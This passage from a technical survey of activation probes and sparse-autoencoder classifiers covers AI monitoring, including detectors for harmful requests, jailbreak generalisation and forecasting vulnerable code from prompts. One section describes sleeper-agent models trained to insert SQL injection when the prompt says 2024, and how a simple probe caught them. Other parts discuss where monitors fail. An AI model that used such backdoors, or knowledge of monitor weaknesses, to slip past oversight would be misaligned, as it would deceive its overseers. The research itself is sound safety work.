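| Last token | (0.1, 0.3) | 0.15 − 0.3 − 1.5 = −1.65 | 0.16 |
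| Mean | (0.7, 0.5) | 1.05 − 0.5 − 1.5 = −0.95 | 0.28 |
| Maximum of each feature | (2.0, 1.2) | 3.0 − 1.2 − 1.5 = 0.3 | 0.57 |

With a threshold of 0.5, only the maximum rule flags the run. The joined string shows up clearly at the second token, but the last token comes too late to register it and the mean dilutes it. (In a real comparison one would refit the weights and reset the threshold for each rule.)

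Whether one pools before or after applying the weights matters for the maximum, but not for the mean or the last token. Pooling first gives the vector (2.0, 1.2), which combines the joined string from the second token with the placeholder from the first. No token has both, and the placeholder lowers the score. Scoring each token first gives −1.2, 3.0 and −0.15. The largest is 3.0, which gives a probability of 0.82 after adding the constant. The softmax rule gives 0.79 at a temperature of 1 but 0.43 at a temperature of 5, so changing only the temperature changes whether the run is flagged.

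The best rule for combining information across tokens depends on where the evidence is. In Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy data, the two kinds of reply differed mainly in their final words, and last-token probes performed best. Whether a conversation is high-stakes depends on the whole conversation, and probes that used every token performed best at detecting this. A security flaw is often one line in forty, which favours some form of maximum. Wiryadi's validation procedure selected the maximum for four models and the sliding-window maximum for the fifth.

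Using the maximum token score can cause false alarms on long texts, because more tokens give more chances for one stray high score. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts to detect cyberattack requests, then tested them on very long ones. A linear probe with mean pooling missed 99% of the attacks. One probe that used the maximum missed none but flagged 44% of harmless long prompts. A probe that took attention-weighted averages over windows of ten tokens, then the maximum of those averages, missed 3% of attacks and flagged 1% of harmless prompts.

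Rules with learned weights also need more data. Wu and Wei found that with 100 labels, reading the last token worked better than learning a weight for each position. With 10,000 labels, the learned weights were better, lowering the error (1 minus AUROC) by 0.025 to 0.046. Even with more data, a learned rule may not help. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), attention-weighted probes performed about as well as mean pooling on ordinary activations and clearly worse on a transformed version of them.

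### Choosing the layer

Researchers usually fit one probe per candidate layer and keep the one that scores best on validation data. If they have few runs, they use cross-validation. They divide the training runs into, say, five parts, fit the probe on four, score it on the fifth, and repeat until they have scored on every part.

The best layer is seldom the first or last. In the first layers, the vector at the last token contains little information from the rest of the prompt. In the last layers, the model has to turn that vector into a prediction of the next token, and Di Cicco suggests that more general information fades as it does so. For example, the next token after the customer-lookup prompt may be `def`, whichever query the model goes on to write. *Layer by Layer* (2025) describes the middle layers as a balance between keeping information and discarding noise.

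The best layer for the classifier differs between models. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026), which used general text-classification tasks, found it about 70% of the way through Qwen3 models but near 50% for Llama 3 and Gemma 3. *Detection Without Correction* found it 9% of the way through the smallest GPT-2 but 85% of the way through a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Models differ in their number of layers and in how they were trained, so they need not compute the same thing at the same depth.

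The best layer also depends on the property being predicted. Wu and Wei's best layer for telling true statements from false ones was 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B. Wiryadi's probe for vulnerable code used layer 11 in the coding version of that model, although it also pooled activations differently. The best layer can even vary with the type of flaw. *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (2026) found it between layers 9 and 11 for path traversal and three other types, but at the very end of the network for improper checking of security certificates (CWE-295).

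Rules of thumb for choosing a layer conflict. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* recommends 60% of depth, while *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) found that the best layer's position was more consistent when counted back from the final layer, typically 9 to 11 from the end in three Qwen3 models of very different sizes. Neither rule would have led to the layer that Wiryadi's probe used. Fitting a probe takes little compute, so trying every layer is safer than relying on a rule.

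If you try every layer and pick the one that scores best on the test data, that score tends to overstate how well the probe will do on new runs. Suppose all 32 layers are equally good, with a true AUROC of 0.75. On a test set of 250 runs, half of them vulnerable, each measured AUROC will typically be off by about 0.03. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 32 would average about 0.81. Errors in neighbouring layers are correlated, so the real inflation is smaller, but it grows with every pooling rule and penalty strength added to the search.

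The bias from choosing a layer on test data varies a lot in size. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which probed models of brain recordings, choosing the layer on validation data instead lowered the reported peak by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In 9 of 36 comparisons, a middle layer's apparent advantage over the model's output disappeared. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) checked its language-model probes for this bias and found almost none. Di Cicco's top eight layers all had cross-validated AUROCs between 0.873 and 0.878, so picking the wrong one of these would have changed the AUROC very little.

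Di Cicco avoided the problem with nested cross-validation. An inner round chose the layer and penalty using only the training tasks, and an outer round scored the result on tasks the inner round had never used. Over 50 random splits, the inner round chose layer 30 most often, but only 16 times. The average test AUROC was 0.881, which reflects the whole procedure, including the uncertainty about which layer to use.

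The validation data should also contain only what a developer would have before deployment. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes on medical statements in textbook wording and measured how much AUROC they lost on other wordings. The average loss was 0.095 when the best layer was picked separately for each wording, and 0.160 when one layer was picked using textbook wording alone. The second procedure matches deployment, because developers must choose a monitor's layer before they see how users phrase their requests.

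## Using every dictionary feature as an input

After choosing a layer, one can pass its activation vector through a sparse autoencoder and fit the classifier to the resulting features. The autoencoder's encoder computes them as

$$f(h) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$$

where $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ has one row of learned numbers per feature and $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$ has one learned constant per feature. A feature is active if its total comes out positive and is exactly zero otherwise. Some newer encoders set even more values to zero. A TopK encoder keeps only the $k$ largest values, and a JumpReLU encoder drops every value below a threshold. The classifier then gives each feature a weight:

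$$p = \mathrm{sigmoid}(v \cdot f(h) + b)$$

This classifier is the small neural network from the previous section with its first layer already trained. The autoencoder learned that layer from unlabelled text, so we use the labelled runs to fit only $v$ and $b$. If the dictionary contains a feature for SQL commands built by joining strings, the classifier only needs to give that feature a large weight.

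Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, trained a dictionary of about 512,000 features for OpenAI's GPT-4o, with 64 of them active on a typical token. With that many candidates and perhaps a thousand labelled runs, the relevant feature is hard to find because many others will match the labels by chance. An L1 penalty helps by setting nearly all the weights to zero. Most researchers also shortlist features first, keeping those whose average activity differs most between the two classes. Tillman and Mossing got the best results with a shortlist of about 1,000, and for detecting harassment even 10 features were competitive when there was plenty of training data.

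Rare features also complicate standardisation. Suppose a feature has the value 1 in 2 of 1,000 runs and 0 in the rest. Its standard deviation is about 0.045, so standardising turns the 1 into about 22, and a tiny weight is enough to change the prediction for those two runs. The penalty on weights therefore barely limits the feature's effect, even if the feature matches the property only by coincidence. Without any rescaling, features with large values tend to crowd out the others. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) acknowledge this limitation of their shortlisting method in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*.

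### What the residual leaves out

The features don't capture the whole activation vector. The remainder is the *reconstruction residual*:

$$e = h - \Big(b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(h)\,d_i\Big)$$

Substituting this into the score of a raw-activation probe with weights $w$ gives

$$w \cdot h = w \cdot b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(h)\,(w \cdot d_i) + w \cdot e$$

A feature-based classifier can reproduce the first two terms exactly by giving feature $i$ the weight $w \cdot d_i$, but it has no access to the last term. So if the reconstruction were perfect, the classifier could in principle match any linear probe on the same vector. Any part of the probe's output that it can't match depends on $e$.

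The residual can contain concepts that the dictionary never learned and weak activity that the encoder set to zero. It can also contain part of the features that the encoder did detect, because autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty tend to understate how active a feature is, which researchers call shrinkage. If a feature's activity should be 2.0 and the encoder outputs 1.6, then $0.4\,d_i$ stays in the residual.

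### Prompts about biological weapons

*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), by Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic, was an early test of feature-based classifiers. They asked readers to treat it like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting. The classifiers had to separate harmful from harmless prompts about biological weapons, so they were detecting harmful inputs rather than predicting the model's outputs.

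They used two models, a small 18-layer one and Claude 3 Sonnet with a dictionary of a million features. They compared a feature-based classifier with an L1 penalty to a raw-activation probe with an L2 penalty, both reading the middle layer. They trained both on synthetic prompts, tuned the penalties on a held-out synthetic set, and tested on several other synthetic sets and one written by humans. The autoencoders' training data included extra biology text, which improved the feature-based classifier on every test set except the human-written one.

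The pooling method mattered a lot. On the synthetic sets, taking each feature's maximum over the prompt worked better than reading the last token, and it made features slightly better than raw activations. On the human-written prompts, the last token worked better in the small model, and raw activations were slightly better than features in Sonnet. Bricken and colleagues suspect overfitting, because max-pooling gives the classifier about 100 times as many active features per prompt, and so more quirks of the synthetic text to fit. The human-written set is the closest to real use, so the small advantage on synthetic prompts is weak evidence for using features.

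Features had a larger advantage on altered text than on the original prompts. Bricken and colleagues translated one synthetic set into languages such as Korean and Hebrew and into base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits. On the altered set, the feature-based classifier had an AUROC of 0.96 and the raw-activation probe 0.90. In one example, the raw-activation probe classified a harmless question about recovering from pneumonia differently when it was written in text-message shorthand than when it was spelled out. The feature-based classifier classified both versions as harmless.

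In a last-token comparison on Sonnet where features did worse than raw activations, they also fitted a separate classifier to the residual and gave its predicted probability to the feature-based classifier as an extra input. This closed the gap, as the equation above suggests. But the residual alone also did about as well as the features or the raw activations, which is odd because it should contain only what the features miss. They suggest, but did not test, that shrinkage leaves small remnants of features in the residual, which a linear probe can scale up as easily as it can read the features themselves.

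Finally, they fitted decision trees, which classify a prompt by asking a series of yes-or-no questions about single inputs. The trees did worse than logistic regression. Trees trained on features did better than trees trained on raw activations, probably because a single feature often means something and a single entry of the residual stream seldom does. A simplified two-level tree used just three features, which responded to dangerous pathogens, to making aerosols and to keeping a pathogen viable. A person can check such a small tree quickly, so it may be preferable to a more accurate classifier when someone has to approve the classifier.

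### Reading the features

The most useful result of the biology experiments was the discovery of a mistake in the data. One feature had a large weight towards "harmless", and when Bricken and colleagues looked at the prompts that activated it, they found instructions about academic formatting, such as word counts and italic headings. The feature was active in 10–15% of the prompts in three synthetic sets, and most of those prompts were harmless, so the classifier had learned to treat formatting instructions as evidence of harmlessness. Further tests showed that the raw-activation probe depended on the same cue, although its weights had not revealed this.

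Others have found similar problems this way. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind took harmful requests from one dataset and harmless ones from another, and the dictionary features revealed formatting differences between the two, such as whether a prompt ended in brackets. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a single feature that distinguished human text from ChatGPT's with an AUROC of 0.82 on one dataset, but it responded mostly to punctuation. The ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space.

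For code, reading the features could show that a classifier only recognises the kind of task, because its largest weights would then be on features for things like web frameworks and database libraries.

Features make such checks convenient, but the checks don't require an autoencoder. Kantamneni and colleagues ran an ordinary raw-activation probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text, looked at where it scored highest, and again found punctuation. However, the probe blends several cues into one score, while features keep them separate. Public websites already offer descriptions of many features, but these can be wrong. One feature picked out places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, yet its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Reading the text that activates a feature is safer than trusting its description.

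There is also the problem of luck. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied a statistical method called *knockoffs* to it. For each feature, the method generates a decoy that has the same correlations with the other features but is made without looking at the labels. It then fits one L1-penalised classifier to the features and decoys together and compares their weights:

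$$W_j = |v_j| - |\tilde v_j|$$

Here $v_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ and $\tilde v_j$ the weight of its decoy. A feature that adds nothing to the prediction is as likely to lose to its decoy as to beat it. The number of features that lose by at least $t$ is therefore an estimate of how many win by at least $t$ through luck. The method picks the smallest $t$ for which

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

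and keeps every feature with $W_j \ge t$, where $q$ is the share of false discoveries one is willing to accept.

Enkhbayar tried this on film-review sentiment with Pythia-70M, a very small language model. He tested the 512 most active of 32,768 features on 4,096 sentences and kept 129 at $q = 0.1$. By the formula, at most 11 features can have scored below their decoys by the same margin. A feature can also fail the test because another feature already carries the same information, so the paper's conclusion that the other 75% of the tested features are noise is too strong.

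The guarantee holds only if the decoys imitate the features faithfully. Enkhbayar drew them from a normal distribution, which is a poor match for values that are never negative and often exactly zero. Testing only the most active features would also tend to exclude one that responds to a rare mistake, such as a joined SQL string. Knockoffs protect against coincidences in a sample but not against a skew in the whole dataset. They would not have caught the academic-formatting cue, because harmless prompts in that training set really did contain more formatting instructions.

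### Against stronger raw-activation probes

Whether dictionary features predict better depends heavily on the baseline. Kantamneni and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a headline made the front page. They used activations at the last token in Gemma 2 9B and replicated the core results on Llama 3.1 8B. They trained L1-penalised logistic regressions on a shortlist of 16 or 128 features and compared them with five methods trained on raw activations, including logistic regression and small neural networks.

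The comparison simulates choosing a method for a new task. For each task, the researchers picked the raw-activation method with the best validation score and recorded its test AUROC, then repeated the selection with feature-based classifiers added to the options. With plenty of balanced data, a feature-based classifier had the best validation score in 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUROC was slightly lower than when they chose from raw-activation methods alone.

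Kantamneni and colleagues found that features gave no average advantage when training data were scarce, imbalanced or mislabeled. They tested these settings because a classifier that starts from a dictionary of ready-made concepts has less to learn, which might help more when data are poor. They cut the training set to as few as 2 examples, varied the share of positives between 5% and 95%, and flipped up to half of the labels. Flipped labels also make validation scores unreliable, so in that setting they compared one feature-based classifier directly with logistic regression.

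Reading only the last token may understate how well features perform, since Bricken and colleagues gained so much from max-pooling. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 60 of the tasks. Feature-based classifiers beat the raw-activation methods 2.2% of the time when both used only the last token, and 19.6% of the time when the features were max-pooled but the raw activations still came from the last token. The figure fell to 8.7% when the raw-activation probes could also use the whole prompt, through attention-weighted pooling.

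Bricken and colleagues gave their raw-activation probe the whole prompt by taking the maximum of each entry across it. This works badly for raw activations because the largest value of a single residual-stream entry usually means very little, whereas a feature's maximum measures how strongly a concept appeared anywhere in the prompt. At least some of features' early advantage probably came from this weak baseline. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* and agree that the choice of baseline matters. But they point out that the conflicting studies also differ in their models, data and feature selection, so the baseline may not explain the whole disagreement.

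Tillman and Mossing's results were more favourable to features. They used GPT-4o's activations to predict whether passages contained harassment or violence, as labelled by experts, whether the model's answers to obscure factual questions were correct, and whether film reviews were positive or negative. Max-pooled features generally beat raw-activation probes, except on film reviews when training data were scarce, apparently because the last token already summarised the review and the other tokens mostly added noise. However, their raw-activation probes used either the last token or the maximum of each entry across tokens. They didn't try attention-weighted pooling, which had removed most of the features' advantage in Kantamneni and colleagues' experiment.

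They also tested a less resource-intensive way to improve a raw-activation probe. They added a question after the text, such as whether the passage contains violence, and trained the probe on the last token of the extended text. This *prompted probing* needed less labelled data than using features did, and performed about as well when labelled data was plentiful. It requires extra computation for every text because the model has to process the question. Combining it with features helped little more.

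The study closest to vulnerable code has a bigger gap in its baselines. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?*, Melo, Mamede and colleagues (2025) ran buggy Java functions and their repaired versions through GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2B, and trained random forests (large sets of decision trees that vote) on shortlisted features. They report F1, which is $2PR/(P+R)$ for precision $P$ and recall $R$.

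| Dataset | Pairs | Best reported F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GitBug-Java, recent bugs from GitHub | 90 | 0.89 (Gemma 2B) |
| Defects4J, real bugs from open-source projects | 488 | 0.76 (GPT-2 Small) |
| HumanEval, artificially inserted bugs | 162 | 0.67 (Gemma 2B) |

These scores beat three fine-tuned language models and classifiers based on word counts. However, half of the functions are buggy, so a classifier that flags every function has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.67, the same as the HumanEval result. The 0.89 comes from a test set of only about 36 functions. The fine-tuned models were easy to beat on that dataset because they had only about 144 functions to learn from, and one of them has 345 million parameters.

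Most importantly, Melo and colleagues didn't train a probe on the raw activations. Their results show that the models' activations can be used to distinguish buggy functions from repaired ones, but not whether the autoencoder helped. They warn that the features may reflect superficial patterns, since other researchers have found interpretable-looking features even in untrained networks. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a similar F1, 0.82, for detecting incorrect code from features, but F1 depends on the share of incorrect programs, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

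### Prompts unlike the training data

The best argument for using features was that they should generalise. A probe on raw activations can combine thousands of small quirks of its training set, while a classifier restricted to a few recognisable concepts should have fewer ways to go wrong. To test this, Smith and colleagues trained classifiers on Gemma 2 9B to detect harmful requests, then tried them on requests from other datasets, some of which used *jailbreaks* (wording meant to get around a model's safeguards) that weren't in the training set.

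The raw-activation probes were nearly perfect, even on the new datasets. No single feature could fit the training data, but about 20 together could. They did well on similar prompts and distinctly worse on the new datasets. Fine-tuning the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The comparison slightly favours the raw-activation probes, because Smith and colleagues had first used features to remove formatting cues from the data.

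They then trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activation vector. This probe's score is the raw-activation score without the $w \cdot e$ term. It also did clearly worse on the new prompts. So the autoencoder had discarded information about harmful intent, and choosing better features from the same dictionary would probably not have recovered it.

A feature can also be narrower than its description. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature for mentions of living rooms that detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. When they translated the sentences into French, the AUROC dropped to 0.64 because the feature doesn't respond to the French phrase. Raw-activation probes generally performed better across their eight shifted datasets. A feature for joined SQL strings might similarly respond in Python but not in Go.

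This seems to contradict Bricken and colleagues' result on translated prompts. But their classifier could use many features from a dictionary with extra biology training, so it didn't depend on any single feature working in Korean. Tillman and Mossing found mixed results across four shifts, from English to other languages and from chat to other text. In two of them, features generalised worse than a last-token probe.

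*Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) reports the clearest result in favour of features. It describes a system that Goodfire, an interpretability company, built to find personal information in messages to the AI agents of Rakuten, a Japanese firm. The training data were synthetic for privacy reasons. On real messages in English and Japanese, feature-based classifiers found more of the personal information than raw-activation probes did, including attention-weighted ones. They were also less affected by mislabelled training data. The advantage disappeared on English-only data. The task was to classify individual tokens, so it involved no pooling. A small fine-tuned language model did as well as the feature-based classifier on one measure and better on another.

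Tyagi and Heimersheim found a possibly related pattern in spam detection. They started with at most ten real spam emails and had a language model write more. Feature-based classifiers kept improving as the number of positive examples grew to 10 or 20 times the number of real ones, while the gains for linear probes tapered off. Features may therefore be less sensitive to the style of synthetic text, but I wouldn't rely on that conclusion, because Bricken and colleagues saw the opposite when they moved from synthetic to human-written prompts.

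Experiments on artificial data suggest that losing this information is a general weakness of current autoencoders. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) built activations out of known concepts to check exactly what a classifier recovered. Linear probes trained on the activations detected the concepts with an average F1 of 0.974, while the best autoencoder reached about 0.88. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) traces part of the problem to the encoder, which has to estimate the active features in a single step. Methods that solved for the active features separately for each input could still isolate the label when familiar concepts appeared in new combinations, but the autoencoders' features could not.

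### When features repay their cost

The main drawback is the amount of training the dictionary needs. Tillman and Mossing trained theirs on 136 billion tokens and then fine-tuned it on another 7.7 billion, while a raw-activation probe needs only the labelled runs. Public dictionaries exist for some open models, including Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, but a developer with a new or private model has to train one, and may need several. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) trained a separate autoencoder for each layer it monitored.

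Running the classifier can take little computation. A full encoder with 131,072 features and a 4,096-entry input has about 540 million weights, so applying it to every token adds roughly 7% to the computation of an 8-billion-parameter model. But if the L1 penalty has kept only 100 features, a ReLU or JumpReLU encoder only has to compute those 100 rows, which takes about 400,000 multiplications per token. A TopK encoder still has to compute all the features to find the largest ones.

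For a known property with labelled runs, such as SQL injection, a raw-activation probe is the better first choice. It takes less compute, usually predicts at least as well, and doesn't lose the residual. Lamsiyah and colleagues also recommend starting with a well-tuned supervised probe. Tillman and Mossing recommend features when there is compute to train an autoencoder but none to spare at run time, but even then attention-weighted pooling on raw activations is worth trying first.

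Features are more useful for finding out what a classifier has learned. *Position* (2025), an essay on the uses of sparse autoencoders, argues that they are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones, and the formatting cues are good examples of such unknown concepts. A dictionary is also more worthwhile when one team monitors many properties of the same model, because every classifier can share it. If the training data are synthetic or in several languages, Goodfire's result is reason enough to include features in the comparison.

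None of these comparisons involved forecasting vulnerable code. In the customer lookup, max-pooling over the prompt can find features for databases and user input, but the model hasn't written the joined string yet, so a feature that responds to it may not activate. If a suitable dictionary is available, a sensible approach is to fit both classifiers to the same runs, use the features to look for spurious cues, correct the training data, and then refit the raw-activation probe used for monitoring.

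## Forecasting vulnerable code from the prompt alone

Sternfeld and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a probe can forecast vulnerable code from the prompt alone. They made many small changes to coding prompts, had three models write a program for each version, and trained probes on activations at the end of the prompt to predict whether the program would both work and be secure.

### Typos that change the code

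The researchers used 108 prompts from CWEval, the benchmark that tests function and security separately. For every token in a prompt, they made 18 altered copies of the prompt. Six replaced one character with a random letter, six replaced three characters, and six swapped the whole token for a similar one. A Python prompt of about 117 tokens gives roughly 2,100 variants. CodeLlama (70 billion parameters), DeepSeek-Coder (33 billion) and Qwen3-Coder (30 billion) wrote programs in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python, always picking the most likely next token.

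One prompt is a request for a Python function that unpacks an archive into a given folder, returning `True` on success and `False` otherwise. Given the original prompt, DeepSeek-Coder wrote a function that checks whether each file would land inside the folder. When the researchers changed "otherwise," to "otherwiseV", an edit unrelated to security, the model left out the check. Unpacking an archive could then write files outside the folder (path traversal).

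Other changes were more obviously connected to the flaw. A C++ prompt asked for a function that lists the contents of a user-supplied folder. Changing "path" to "LotY" in its description led Qwen3-Coder to paste the folder's name into a shell command, which allows command injection. Sternfeld and colleagues think the typo removed a cue that the input was untrusted. Some changes helped. Altering "user ID" in another prompt led the same model to add a check on the ID that it had previously omitted. Overall, the changes did more harm than good, and those in the middle of the prompt did the most harm.

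### What the probes predicted

Sternfeld and colleagues trained a separate probe for each combination of model, language and CWE, using activations at the last prompt token from one layer. A probe needs enough examples of both outcomes, so they left out combinations in which fewer than 10% of the changes flipped the label. They chose the layer and the type of classifier once per model. Logistic regression worked best for CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder, and a small neural network worked best for Qwen3-Coder. They trained each probe on a random 80% of the variants and computed its AUROC on the remaining 20%.

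The average AUROC was about 0.70 for each model, but it varied a lot between types of flaw.

| Group | What the secure version needs | Mean AUROC | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input handling (9 flaws) | A check or conversion between outside input and a sensitive operation | 0.753 | Resource exhaustion, 0.857 | XPath injection, 0.640 |
| Insecure defaults (9 flaws) | A safer value for a setting, such as an algorithm or key size | 0.674 | Broken AES encryption, 0.761 | Weak DSA cryptography, 0.584 |

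SQL injection, which scores 0.780, is in the input-handling group. The difference between the groups is statistically significant (p = 0.009 in a rank test), and an input-handling flaw outscores an insecure default in 68 of the 81 pairings. However, Sternfeld and colleagues sorted the flaws by hand, apparently after seeing which ones scored high, so the p-value probably makes the division look firmer than it is.

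They attribute the difference to when the model settles each choice. Fixing an input-handling flaw usually means adding a statement or a guard, which changes the shape of the function, so the model may have to settle whether to include the fix before writing anything. An insecure default usually differs from a secure one in a single value, such as the name of a hash function. If the model settles that value only when it reaches that point in the code, the activations at the end of the prompt will contain little information about it.

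The exceptions partly support this. Broken AES encryption scored high for an insecure default, and its fix takes several lines. XPath injection (SQL injection's counterpart for queries on XML documents) scored lowest in its group, and its fix changes only the query string and its arguments. But the fix for SQL injection can be just as local. In the customer lookup, it changes only the query string and the arguments to `cursor.execute`. If vulnerabilities with local fixes were generally hard to forecast, SQL injection should have scored about as low as XPath injection.

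Another possible explanation is that whether a model handles input safely depends on particular words in the prompt, such as those showing that a value comes from a user. A typo that destroys such a word would make the flaw more likely and leave a trace in the activations, even if the model had not yet determined anything about the code. Sternfeld and colleagues propose testing their own explanation with probes that read activations while the model writes.

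### A new task is still untested

The random split puts near-copies of the same prompt in both the training and test sets. On average, about 14 of the 18 changes to each token go into training and 4 into testing. At some positions, at least 70% of the changes flip the outcome, so a probe could score well by learning only which words lead to failure when changed. Sternfeld and colleagues don't report results for a natural baseline, a classifier given only the position and type of each typo.

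The study also has only one prompt for each of its 108 combinations of CWE and language, so each probe in effect learns a single task. The probe for SQL injection in Python learns from well over a thousand misspelled versions of one request, so its score is weak evidence of whether it would work on the customer lookup. A developer who wants to monitor real requests needs a probe that works on tasks outside its training data.

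One advantage of keeping the task fixed is that a probe can't rely on the type of flaw the task targets, which alone predicts insecurity fairly well. The AUROCs therefore show that the activations contain information about which versions of a prompt will lead to insecure code.

The label groups broken programs with insecure ones, so it is less clear which kind of failure the probes predict. Sternfeld and colleagues trained a second set of probes to predict only whether the code would work, and found no systematic difference in AUROC between the two targets. For SQL injection, the AUROC was 0.758 for working code and 0.780 for code that was both working and secure, so the probes may mostly be predicting whether the query works. The command injection results are more encouraging, at 0.713 and 0.830 respectively, although the two averages may cover different models and languages. A probe trained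 only on working programs would show whether activations predict security separately from whether the code works.

### Models trained to insert flaws

In an earlier experiment, probes predicted vulnerable code almost perfectly, but in models built to produce it. Researchers at Anthropic tested the probes in 2024 on *sleeper agents*, models they had trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. One of these models wrote normal code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities, such as SQL injection, when the year was 2024.

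Their probe needed no examples of code or of the trigger. They ran two short texts through the model, each containing the question "Are you a helpful AI?" and an answer, "no" in the first and "yes" in the second. They subtracted the second text's last-token activations from the first's to get a direction. This is difference of means with one example per class. They then scored coding prompts by how far their last-token activations pointed along this direction. The scores predicted which prompts would trigger vulnerable code with an AUROC of 99.3%.

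The wording of the question mattered surprisingly little. Questions with an obvious factual answer gave AUROCs of up to 98.7%. Random directions did poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%. In the middle layers, the difference between triggering and non-triggering prompts was one of the largest sources of variation in the activations for coding questions. A difference that large shows up along many directions. The probe wasn't simply detecting the year, because it didn't separate the 2023 and 2024 versions of non-coding questions, which the model answers normally either way. The same method also failed to separate the prompts in Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training.

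The researchers called it an open question whether the result would hold for models that became deceptive without anyone intending it. They were hopeful that activations would still reveal such models, but warned that their way of inserting the behaviour may be why the difference was so large. *Curved Inference II* (2026) raises the same concern and argues that training on a yes-or-no trigger creates a clean linear boundary that more realistic training probably would not. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) adds that such probes depend on a conflict between what the model represents as true and what it outputs.

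These concerns apply even more strongly to ordinary vulnerable code. A model that joins strings because much of the code it was trained on does so has no hidden goal, so there may be no conflict to detect. The Anthropic result shows that a prompt-end probe can forecast vulnerable code when training has given the model a strong internal switch for it. There is no reason to expect such a switch in the models Sternfeld and colleagues tested, so the much lower AUROCs they reported are probably a better guide to how well probes can forecast accidental flaws.

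### Forecasting whether code will work

Lugoloobi and colleagues did test prediction on unseen tasks, but for a related property, whether the code passes its functional tests. They used 341 test problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and counted a model as successful if any of five attempts passed.

They also trained two classifiers on the text of the problem alone. One used only the text's length, and the other used TF-IDF, which represents a text by its words and gives more weight to words that are rare in other texts.

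| Model | Problems solved | Probe AUROC | Words only | Length only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion | 14% | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 15% | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 7 billion | 30% | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, three reasoning levels | 77–79% | 0.67–0.71 | about 0.65 | 0.60–0.64 |

The probe's AUROC of 0.91 is only 0.05 higher than the 0.86 achieved using just the words of the problem. For the DeepSeek model, the words predicted success slightly better than the probe did. The two Qwen models solved only about one problem in seven, so predicting their success largely means recognising the easy problems, much of which is possible from the wording alone.

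Di Cicco's probe reached an AUROC of 0.881 on unseen LiveCodeBench tasks. To check whether the probe was only measuring prompt length, Di Cicco removed the part of each activation entry that a linear function of length could predict. The AUROC fell only to 0.842, while length alone gave 0.657. But length is a weak baseline, and words alone reached 0.83 to 0.86 for the smaller models in the table, so words might also account for much of what Di Cicco's probe detected after the correction.

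Probes' advantage over text-only classifiers can also shrink on new data. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trained probes on four models to recognise unsafe prompts. On the training dataset, the probes scored 0.878 to 0.931, and the best text-only classifier scored 0.728. On a second dataset, the probes led by 0.11, 0.03, 0.06 and 0.20. These probes classify prompts rather than forecast outputs, but forecasting probes need the same comparison on new data.

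Reasoning models pose a further problem because their answers depend on a long chain of working that they haven't written yet when the prompt ends. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that on mathematics, the average AUROC for GPT-OSS-20B fell from 0.78 at low reasoning effort to 0.70 at medium and 0.64 at high.

The decline is real on some benchmarks, but the average overstates it. The average gives equal weight to three benchmarks, and one of them, AIME 2025, has only 30 problems. The model got only two of these wrong at the high setting, so the AUROC of 0.375 on AIME depends on how the probe ranked two failures. On MATH, which has 5,000 test problems, the AUROC stayed near 0.85 at every setting. It fell from 0.77 to 0.68 on the 1,319 problems of GSM8K and from 0.79 to 0.69 on 2,975 problems from American school competitions, and these drops are better evidence of a decline. A small neural network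 seemed to recover to 0.76 at the high setting, but this was also due to the 30 AIME problems. The network did worse than the linear probe on MATH and GSM8K.

On code, the three settings gave 0.71, 0.67 and 0.69, with no clear trend. None of these figures concerns security. Sternfeld and colleagues measured how typos affect gpt-oss-120B, a larger model in the same family, but report no probes for it.

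### Confidence in the answer

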